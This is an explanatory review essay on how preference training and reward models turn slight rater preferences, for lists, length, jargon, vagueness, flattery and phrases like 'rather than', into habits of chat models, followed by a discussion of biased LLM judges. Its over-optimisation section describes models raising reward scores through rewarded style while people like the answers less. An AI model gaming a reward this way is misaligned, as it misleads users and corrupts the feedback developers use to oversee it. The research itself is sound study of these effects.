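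*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) builds a theory on processing fluency. Professional-sounding prose used to take effort to produce, so readers had some reason to treat it as a sign of expertise. Models now produce it easily, but readers still trust it as they did before, which the paper calls a "Fluency Trap". This is a plausible account of how hurried raters judge answers, but the paper argues from older psychology and doesn't test the theory on ratings of model answers.

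### Flattery, fluff and fog

Ordinary preference data don't show which feature of an answer made the rater prefer it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore built pairs of answers that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one of five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

To make a pair for jargon, for example, the researchers had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer with more jargon, and then rewrite that version without the jargon. Raters compared the two rewrites and never saw the original, so any oddities from rewriting should appear in both. Each feature had 100 such pairs, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

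The researchers then ran four open reward models on the same pairs. Both people and reward models chose the more structured answer about nine times out of ten. People chose the longer version 33.7 per cent of the time, compared with 60.1 per cent for the reward models. For jargon, the figures were 20.9 and 47.5 per cent. The reward models also chose the vague version in about 61 per cent of pairs, much more often than people did. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it somewhat less often.

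People therefore don't share every bias of the reward models. They liked lists, but when two answers differed mainly in padding or jargon, they usually chose the one without it. Oppenheimer's experiments would predict the result for jargon. Longer answers do tend to win in ordinary preference data, but their extra length often comes with extra content.

Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of the pairs. This is poor agreement, since choosing at random would give disagreement on about half, but the rate varied widely between features. For jargon, it was above 50 per cent. Given how often the models and the raters each preferred jargon, they would have disagreed on about 49 per cent of pairs even if their choices were unrelated, so the models' scores did not help predict which answers people preferred on this feature.

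Some of the disagreement comes from the raters themselves. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. For length the rate was 71.9 per cent, so the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. On the other pairs, one changed vote could have reversed the majority. Agreement on vagueness was much higher, at 85.7 per cent, but three of the researchers did that judging themselves because the questions were about research on language processing.

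The reward models' preferences may come from their training data. All four were trained on the same collection of preference data, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from it. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. The researchers call these human choices, though models labelled some of the datasets in the collection.

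The data, then explain the preference for structure fairly well, and they also help to explain the results for jargon. A reward model couldn't learn from a 54 per cent win rate that people dislike jargon, and the models ended up with almost no preference either way. Raters may have noticed jargon less in the training pairs, where the answers differed in many other ways too. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, the link between the feature and the preferred answer was about as weak in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, so simple imbalances in the labels don't account for the reward models' preference for long or vague answers. Across the five features, the correlation with the reward models' choices averaged 0.36 and the correlation with people's choices averaged −0.12. Further training on pairs in which the jargon-filled or vague answer loses does move the models closer to people,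 which shows that data can change such a preference but not where it came from.

### A slight taste for certain words

Juzek and Ward studied the individual words that chat models overuse. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and compared the continuations. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of these significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

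This comparison can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training, because the tuned model had been through both. Juzek and Ward argue that preference training is the most plausible cause, since they know of no evidence that the other differences lead to overused words. But SFT examples often come from other models and may contain the same words.

To test the link with human choices, the researchers reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had the tuned Llama write 500 new abstracts from each set. They discarded any that contained "delve" or another of the 21 most notorious AI words. From the rest they selected 30 pairs that matched in length but differed as much as possible in their number of words that the tuned model uses especially often. The participants came from countries in Africa, Asia and elsewhere where English is widely used, because AI companies often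 hire raters there. The participants chose the version with more of the model's frequent words 52.4 per cent of the time.

Juzek and Ward's own figures cast doubt on this preference, which the researchers describe as highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although 213 people gave about 19 each. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and compared its estimate of 0.524 with zero. The relevant comparison is with 0.5, an even split. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split (p ≈ 0.13). The experiment is consistent with a slight preference for these words, and nearly as consistent with no preference.

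The preference also seemed to depend on the word. In pairs where the wordier version contained "nuanced", participants chose that version 46.6 per cent of the time, against 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. "Nuanced" may have stood out and put readers off, as "delve" does now. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only after the experiment and say that it needs more data.

If raters do prefer the words that chat models overuse, it may be because they skim unfamiliar text and treat certain words as a mark of quality. Raters also tend to be young, so they may favor words that are on the rise, and nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chat models existed. In earlier work, Juzek and Ward found no support for some commentators' suggestion that the words are more common in the raters' own varieties of English.

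### The case of "rather than"

Zamaraeva and colleagues looked for the same kind of influence by counting "rather than" in 4,744 papers on language processing from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. The rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words. Recent models use the phrase even more. Given only the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019, GPT-6-sol wrote papers with 1.98 uses per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals and 0.08 in papers written by GPT-4o, an older model.

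Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, without seeing which paper each use came from. One found 11.5 per cent of the 2026 uses annoying, and the other 8.3 per cent. For 2019 the figures were 1.6 per cent and zero. Of the 66 uses that annoyed the more tolerant annotator, only 19 annoyed the other. In the annoying uses, the writer tended to praise one option and disparage the other, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". Both annotators were also annoyed more often by uses that disclaim a stronger claim, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", than by other uses, one of them much more so than the other.

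Zamaraeva and colleagues used four open preference datasets to estimate how much a contrastive pattern changes the odds that a rater chooses an answer, controlling for the answer's length. An odds ratio of 1 means the pattern makes no difference. An answer that would otherwise win half its comparisons would win about 58 per cent at an odds ratio of 1.37, and about 55 per cent at 1.24.

| Pattern | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
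|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

The human raters favoured answers with "rather than" more strongly than the model judges did. This correlation doesn't show that they liked the phrase itself. Answers that weigh one option against another may be more thoughtful, and raters may choose them for that reason. The theory that human preferences drove the rise of "rather than" also doesn't easily explain what happened to its nearest synonym, "instead of". HelpSteer3's raters favoured "instead of" even more, yet its rate in papers fell from 0.165 to 0.105 per 1,000 words between 2019 and 2026.

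Zamaraeva and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the contrasting phrase by giving single sentences to four reward models. They prepared 424 real sentences in three versions. In an invented example, the original sentence is "We tuned the threshold on held-out data rather than on test data." The second version drops "rather than on test data". The third, a control, replaces it with a phrase of about the same length that contains no contrast, such as "from the same two hospitals".

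All four reward models gave higher average scores to the sentences with the "rather than" clause than to the shortened ones. More than half of this gain came from having extra text in that position, because the control versions, which also had extra text there, gained too. But the original sentence beat the control in 67 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Something beyond length therefore seems to raise the scores, either the contrast itself or the content of the rejected alternative. In three of the four models, the clauses that had annoyed the stricter annotator raised scores more than those that had not. All four models belong to one family, so other reward models may behave differently.

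A third test used answers from UltraFeedback. When its developers collected these from models, they added a randomly chosen instruction to each prompt, such as to be helpful or to be honest. The odds of using "rather than" were 1.15 times as high under the honesty instruction as under the helpfulness instruction, and the odds of "not X but Y" were 1.34 times as high. The odds of the more emphatic "not only X but Y" were 0.68 times as high. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that one easy way to look honest is to mention a bolder claim and decline to make it. Because the instructions were assigned at random, this test gives stronger evidence of causation than the odds ratios for raters' choices. But it covered only models from 2023 and instructions given in the prompt, and training a model to be honest may have a different effect.

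The same researchers also have evidence against the idea that preference training created the habit. They had Tülu 3 8B write papers at three points in its training. For papers based on titles and abstracts from 2019, "rather than" appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 words after SFT, 0.09 times after DPO and 0.04 times in the final model. When the titles and abstracts were from 2026, the rate fell from 0.44 to 0.22 and then 0.21. These papers were short and few of them contained the phrase, so the test could have missed a small effect. The preferences in Tülu's data also came from GPT-4o, with an odds ratio of only 1.09, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of the stronger human preference in the HelpSteer datasets. Still, Tülu went through the whole standard training sequence without picking up the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the preference data and objectives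 of commercial models are responsible, but those aren't public.

### What a comparison of two answers leaves out

If about nine uses in ten annoy nobody in particular, the phrase may not seem worth worrying about. But a reader of a whole paper meets it several times. If each use annoys a reader with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of $k$ uses does so is

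$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The median paper from 2026 has six uses. For the stricter annotator, $p$ is 0.115, so the probability that at least one of the six is annoying is $1 - 0.885^6$, or about 52 per cent. For the more tolerant annotator, it is about 41 per cent. Using the actual number of uses in each paper, Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51 per cent of the 2026 papers contain at least one annoying use by the stricter annotator's standard and 42 per cent by the more tolerant one's, against about 1 per cent or less of the 2019 papers.

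The formula would exaggerate the problem if writers who use the phrase often also used it more carefully, but they don't seem to. In papers with 35 or more uses, both annotators found 12 per cent of the uses annoying, about the same as or more than in the ordinary papers. A weaker point is that both annotators wrote the study and expected the recent uses to annoy them more. They couldn't see the year of each sentence, but the expectation may have made them more sensitive to the phrase in general, which would raise $p$.

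Comparing two short answers is a poor way to detect this drawback. When one answer contains the phrase once and the other doesn't, the phrase usually annoys nobody and may make the answer sound a little more careful, so across many comparisons the answer with the phrase wins slightly more often than it loses. And when raters record only which answer they prefer, a faintly pleased rater counts as much as an irritated one.

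A reward model trained on these choices also can't account for how many other answers contain the same phrase, because its score $r(x, y)$ depends on only one prompt and one answer. If a phrase adds a little to the score, its ten-thousandth use adds as much as its first. A rater comparing two full-length papers could notice a repeated phrase and mark the paper down for it, but that comparison still wouldn't capture the experience of someone who reads similar model prose in emails, reports and search results every day.

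People who read a lot of one model's output describe its style as repetitive. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* quotes a critic of DeepSeek R1's fiction who says that after about ten samples, a reader can recognise the style on sight from habits such as italicising the last word of a sentence. The critic adds that asking for a different story brings more of the same. The post conjectures that people with minimal training rated the styles the model tried out. A rater who saw only one or two of these stories might have found the same habits fresh.

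On this view, readers tire of model prose because they have seen so much of it, and the prose may not be bad in itself. The evidence is mixed. The stricter annotator in the "rather than" study felt increasingly sensitive to the phrase, and found a larger share of 2026 uses annoying in a later session (17.9 per cent, up from 11.5). But the annotator's rate stayed flat within the original labelling. Research on processing fluency might even suggest the opposite effect, because repeating a statement usually makes it easier to process and more believable. A phrase could become both easier to read and more tiresome, but nobody seems to have measured both in the same readers.

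### When raters are right to prefer clear structure

It can be reasonable to prefer a readable, well-organised answer, because part of an answer's value is how easily a person can use it. Someone assembling a bookshelf can follow numbered steps more easily than a paragraph, and someone comparing phone plans will probably want a table. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the more structured version about 90 per cent of the time even though the two versions were meant to have the same content, and it would be odd to call all of those choices mistakes. Oppenheimer's students also had good reason to mark down the inflated essays, since the longer words made the text harder to read and added nothing.

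Raters' preference for readable answers becomes a problem when an answer is easier to read because it leaves out something the rater doesn't know is missing. For example, a model can translate a difficult text into simple prose by dropping the details that made it difficult, and a reader who doesn't know the original language will notice only that the translation reads well. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) hypothesizes that people may favour the readable version over the faithful one, especially when the source is complex, because complexity makes faithfulness harder to judge. The same difficulty arises when an answer states a false claim confidently.

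To tell the two situations apart, researchers could have raters choose between two answers, check the facts, and then choose again. If many raters changed their minds, they had first judged the content by its surface features. The closest experiment described here compared vague and specific answers about language research, using judges who knew the field. They chose the vague answers much less often than the reward models did. Raters who didn't know the field might have chosen differently, since an answer that touches on ten topics can look more thorough than one that explains a single topic well.

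## How optimisation turns a slight preference into a habit

Many of the preferences in the last section were slight. In one human dataset, containing "rather than" raised an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50 to about 55 per cent. A model that reproduced this preference in proportion would use the phrase only a little more often. Preference training can go much further, because it pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers. The exact solution to the objective in the first section shows how much further.

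### The exact solution

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big]$$

Now take the starting model's probabilities, multiply each one by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by the total so that they add up to 1 again:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

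Solving this for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and substituting it into the objective makes the rewards cancel, which leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit this solution to earlier work. Nobody can compute it directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But $Z(x)$ cancels when we compare two answers $A$ and $B$:

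$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{\beta}\Big)$$

DPO, the method that needs no separate reward model, relies on this cancellation. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last equation for the difference in rewards and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

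DPO adjusts the chat model until this formula fits the recorded choices as well as possible. It therefore has the same optimum as RLHF, so what follows applies to both.

### From 55 per cent to 86 per cent

Suppose raters choose the answer with a style feature, such as a bulleted list, 55 per cent of the time when everything else is equal. In the Bradley-Terry model, the feature is then worth a reward of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If 10 per cent of the starting model's answers contain a list, the odds of a list are 1 to 9, and at the optimum they are $\exp(0.2/\beta)$ times as high.

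With the same rater preference, lists appear in 23 per cent of answers at $\beta = 0.2$, 45 per cent at $\beta = 0.1$ and 86 per cent at $\beta = 0.05$. The multiplier rises from about 2.7 at $\beta = 0.2$ to about 55 at $\beta = 0.05$.

In effect, training raises the raters' odds of 11 to 9 to the power $1/\beta$. The model's behaviour shifts in proportion to the preference only at $\beta = 1$, where the share of answers with lists rises from 10 per cent to 12. A slight dislike grows in the same way. If raters chose the answer with the list 45 per cent of the time, lists would fall to 0.2 per cent of answers at $\beta = 0.05$. Preference training could therefore also remove a habit. The tuned Llama models lack em dashes, for example, although nobody knows whether they lost them this way.

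Several slight preferences can combine into a recognisable style. Suppose five features each appear independently in 10 per cent of the starting model's answers, and raters favour each one 55 to 45. One in 100,000 of the starting model's answers has all five features, but at the optimum for $\beta = 0.05$, nearly half do.

The example assumes that a list gets the same bonus in a letter of condolence as in a recipe. It also assumes that answers with lists are otherwise as good as those without, and that training reaches the optimum. Real reward models can learn that lists suit some prompts better than others, and developers usually stop training well before the optimum. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving $\beta$.

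### A preference for probable answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the same solution to explain why tuned models repeat themselves. They suggest that raters have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text over equally good unfamiliar text. They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under the base model, and they assume that the reward has the form

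$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. In the exact solution, the typicality term becomes $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} / \beta)$, which is the same as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,\alpha/\beta}$. The noise cancels because it is equal for all answers to a prompt. This gives

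$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Among equally useful answers the last factor is constant, so training raises the starting probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales them. Suppose a model starts with two equally good wordings for a sentence and uses them 60 and 40 per cent of the time. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, the power is 4. Since $0.6^4$ is about 0.130 and $0.4^4$ about 0.026, the split becomes 84 to 16. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 also raises probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, but it does so for single tokens instead of whole answers.

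The effect is much stronger when there are many alternatives. Suppose a model can produce 91 equally good jokes about cars, and it produces one of them 10 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent of the time. If those probabilities are raised to the power of 4 and rescaled to add up to 1, it produces the favourite 99 per cent of the time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a chat model asked five times for a joke about cars gave the same one every time, about a flat tyre and a fork in the road.

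To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for how correct and how helpful each answer is. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal ratings for correctness, the more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had a 59 per cent chance of the higher rating. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, though these comparisons didn't control for correctness. GPT-4 had labelled one of those four datasets, so the pattern doesn't come only from human raters.

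These results are good evidence that the bias exists, but they don't show how strongly it narrows a model's output. The estimates of $\alpha$ use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 estimated from the average is equivalent to less than 0.003 in the formula. At $\beta = 0.1$ the power is then 1.03, and a 60/40 split hardly changes. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would give a power of 6.7 and a split of 94 to 6. The bias could still matter a lot for answers as short as a joke, especially with a small $\beta$. Taken literally, the formula also favours short answers, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, but RLHF has tended to make answers longer.

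The pairs matched on correctness may also have differed in other ways, such as clarity. A muddled answer is less probable and less helpful than a clear one, so a rater who marks it down isn't biased. The derivation also assumes that the base model and the reference model are the same, although the reference is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Typicality bias explains repetition better than it explains the particular words that chat models overuse. Sharpening a distribution favours the choice that was already most likely, but the base version of Llama 3.2 3B hardly ever used "nuanced", a word its tuned version overuses. A separate bonus for such words, as in the list example, would explain this more easily.

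Whatever causes the repetition, the tuned models can still give other answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with an ordinary request.

### A reward for length alone

Length was the first style feature that researchers studied closely in this way. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of preference data: human comparisons of answers to general questions, technical answers ranked by upvotes, and dialogue that a model had written under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning method in RLHF at the time. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens for general questions, from 203 to 257 for technical ones and from 59 to 94 for dialogue.

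The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that measured only length. For a target of $L$ tokens, it was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\mathrm{length}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

which is highest when the answer has exactly the target length. Simulated raters built on OpenAI models compared the results with answers from the SFT model.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
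|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the data where the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between learned reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

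By this measure, a reward with no information about the question did about as well as one trained on tens of thousands of preferences. Even if the simulated raters liked long answers, that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers worked much worse for general questions and dialogue, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained with the length reward. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. Padding an answer with repetition would have moved the model far from its starting point, so it may have had to add description instead. When they removed the penalty, the win rates fell to 53 per cent for general questions and 51 per cent for dialogue.

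The first two rows show that much of the amplification happens before reinforcement learning starts. People chose the longer answer to general questions less than 56 per cent of the time, but length correlated strongly with the scores of the reward model trained on those choices. The researchers tracked the reward models through training and found that, for most pairs, the models never made confident predictions. Those they did make were mostly for pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. The models also made many confident mistakes, nearly all in favour of the longer answer. Length was easy to learn, and on general questions the reward model had learned little else, since it predicted only 61.5 per cent of the choices correctly.

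Tripling the KL penalty cut the average answer to general questions from 230 tokens to 120, as the exact solution would suggest, but hardly changed the length of answers to technical questions or in dialogue. The 2 per cent in the table is less certain than it looks, because PPO lengthened the model's answers to general questions so much that few could be compared with earlier answers of equal length. With the higher penalty, the figure was 15 per cent.

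These were small models from 2023 with weak reward models, and developers have since found ways to correct for length. But the same thing can happen with any feature that a reward model learns easily.

### A few hundred pairs with lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced bold type and lists from the preference data to the finished model. For each feature, they removed every example containing it from a version of UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's judgments, and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added a small number of pairs in which an answer with the feature beat the same answer without it. They tested the reward models on 200 further pairs that differed only in the feature, so an unbiased model should prefer each version about half the time.

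Without extra pairs favouring lists in the data, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51 per cent of the time. This rose to 71.5 per cent when such pairs made up 0.14 per cent of the data (at most about 100 pairs), and to 77.5 per cent when they made up 0.7 per cent. Pairs favouring bold type, also at 0.7 per cent of the data, raised the preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

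A few examples were enough to have this effect because the rest of the data contained no lists. The reward model's only evidence about lists came from the added pairs, and in every one the answer with a list won. In ordinary data, some answers with lists lose, so it would probably take more pairs to produce the same bias.

The researchers then used a reward model biased towards bold type and lists, both to choose among a chat model's answers and to train the model. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the chat model unchanged. It draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $n$ increased from 1 to 256, the share of answers with bold type rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent.

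Training had a larger effect. The next table shows the results of training an SFT model that hardly used bold type. Offline DPO collects all its pairs from that starting model. Iterative DPO has three rounds, and each round collects new pairs from the latest model and uses that model as the reference. The last row is a model that another project, RLHFlow, trained from the same SFT model on ordinary preferences, with no added pairs. The last three columns are scores on school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH) and short programming tasks (HumanEval).

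| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 82.1 | 30.9 | 64.0 |

In the three biased runs, formatting changed a great deal, while the scores for mathematics and programming hardly changed. The RLHFlow model is perhaps the most telling case, because nobody deliberately added a bias to its data. In RLHFlow's published collection of 700,000 pairs, bold type appears in 2.4 per cent of the preferred answers and 1.7 per cent of the rejected ones. A reward model trained on that collection preferred the bold version in 95.5 per cent of the test pairs. The project's final chat model used bold type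 in more than 40 per cent of its answers, about a hundred times as often as before.

The iterative run also gives a rough check on the exact solution. If every round reaches its optimum, three rounds have the same effect as a single round with $\beta$ divided by three, because each new reference includes the previous bonus. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold type by about 12, and the first round of iterative DPO had a similar effect. Two more rounds like that would have brought bold type to about 86 per cent of answers, but the actual figure was 27 per cent. PPO started with a $\beta$ of only 0.01. At that value, even the 55 per cent preference from the example would put a feature in practically every answer. The exact solution therefore predicts the direction of the change well, but real training produces a much smaller change.

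### Over-optimisation

A reward model's score partly reflects what raters value and partly reflects error. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers therefore favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. The harder a developer optimises, the more of the gain in score comes from error. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while people like the answers less, which is known as reward over-optimisation. Singhal and colleagues cite earlier work that found this, including an OpenAI project in which too much optimisation produced pathological summaries. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

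A model can easily gain reward by changing its style, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues argue that this is easier than improving the content. One reason is that the starting model can already write in the rewarded style. Training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and in the DPO experiments above it produced five per prompt. A model that used lists in a quarter of its answers had plenty of examples to learn from. But if it solves a certain problem correctly one time in a thousand, only about one in 200 batches of five will contain a correct solution.

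A model also carries over what it learns about style from one prompt to the next. If lists earn a higher reward, training pushes the model towards them whether the question is about soup or tax law, so thousands of prompts reinforce the same habit. Learning the right answer to the tax question doesn't improve the model's answer about soup. The reward model can also detect a list whatever the subject, but it can reliably reward a correct answer only if it can identify the answer as correct.

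### Models that are too varied

Preference training doesn't always make a model's output less varied, though the argument so far suggests it should. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which RLHF reduced the variety of summaries but didn't meaningfully change the variety of answers to general instructions. Preference training isn't always the main cause of a loss of variety either. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost most of its diversity in SFT and very little in DPO.

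Skobelev and colleagues found that some tuned models write more varied programs than people do. They divided the similarity among each model's solutions by the similarity among human solutions, and before any further fine-tuning this ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across their four chat models. Both Qwen models were below 1, so their programs varied more than people's, and both Gemma models were above 1. But the larger Qwen model was too uniform on opinion surveys, so whether a model is too narrow or too varied can depend on the task.

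The exact solution compares a tuned model with its own starting point, so this doesn't refute it. The Qwen models may have been even more varied before tuning. The human programs had also all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, which allows more variety because a program can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right.

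## Models as judges, public leaderboards and the reuse of model output

Developers now get much of their preference data from other language models. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid their raters a dollar per comparison. At that rate a million comparisons would cost a million dollars, and a model can produce them faster and for much less. In October 2024 LMArena, which runs a public leaderboard of chat models, wrote that developers optimise most language models with a model judge or a reward model that approximates human preference.

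Models have taken over this work in several ways. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model reads two answers and a written principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. The model judged which answers were harmless, while people still judged which were helpful. Other developers give the judge a rubric, which lists criteria and the points an answer earns for meeting each one.

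A model can also grade its own answers. In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta had Llama 2 70B score its answers out of five, then trained it on pairs made from the best and worst of them. Part of the score explicitly rewarded polish. The rubric gave the fourth point to well-organised answers clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth to engaging answers that showed expert knowledge.

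### From a judge prompt to a reward

Nik Khah and Bahreini used a simple judge prompt to compare short stories. It contains the writing prompt and two stories, labelled Response A and Response B, and ends with the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response". The verdict comes from the probabilities that the judge gives to "A" and "B" as the next token, which a program rescales to add up to 1.

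Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.48 and "B" 0.12, with the rest going to other tokens. When these two are rescaled to sum to 1, the first story gets 0.8. Many judges favour a particular position, so the program swaps the stories and repeats the comparison. The same story, now labelled B, gets 0.6. The average of 0.7 is the judge's preference for that story, and the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 is a sign of position bias.

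Nik Khah and Bahreini used these probabilities only to measure the judges, but Constitutional AI used similar ones as training data. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.7 probability of preferring one story means that its reward is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, higher than the other's. A reward model can learn this difference as it would from human choices.

Changing one word in the prompt can change what the judge measures. The researchers tested judges from two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, on 60 pairs, each containing a story and a copy with its words in random order. When asked which was "better", every judge chose the intact story at least 88 per cent of the time. When asked which was "more creative", the two base models still chose the intact story, but all five tuned models failed. Most of the tuned models tended to answer "A" whichever story came first.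 Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled text 87 per cent of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". A developer who used that model's answers to reward creativity would be training a model to write nonsense.

### Do judges prefer text like their own?

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models tend to rate their own writing above other text, and that models fine-tuned to recognise their own writing favour it more. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text simply because that text is better, which makes such results hard to interpret.

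One solution is to compare how different judges rate the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with eight models that ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest, so answer quality can't explain the result.

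The bias is smaller in some other settings. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whole model families in the same way. Compared with other judges, a large Gemma model favoured smaller models from its own family by 3.8 percentage points and a Llama model did so by 2.6, while a Qwen model marked down models from its own family by 2.8. The bias may be smaller partly because these judges were rating related models rather than themselves.

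Also in 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that self-preference is a preference for familiar text. They found that model judges give higher scores than people do to text with low perplexity, regardless of who wrote it. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for the model to predict, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity.

Familiarity can't explain every such bias, though. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), model judges preferred a reasoning model's stories in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred them 55.2 per cent of the time. Yet those stories had higher perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges.

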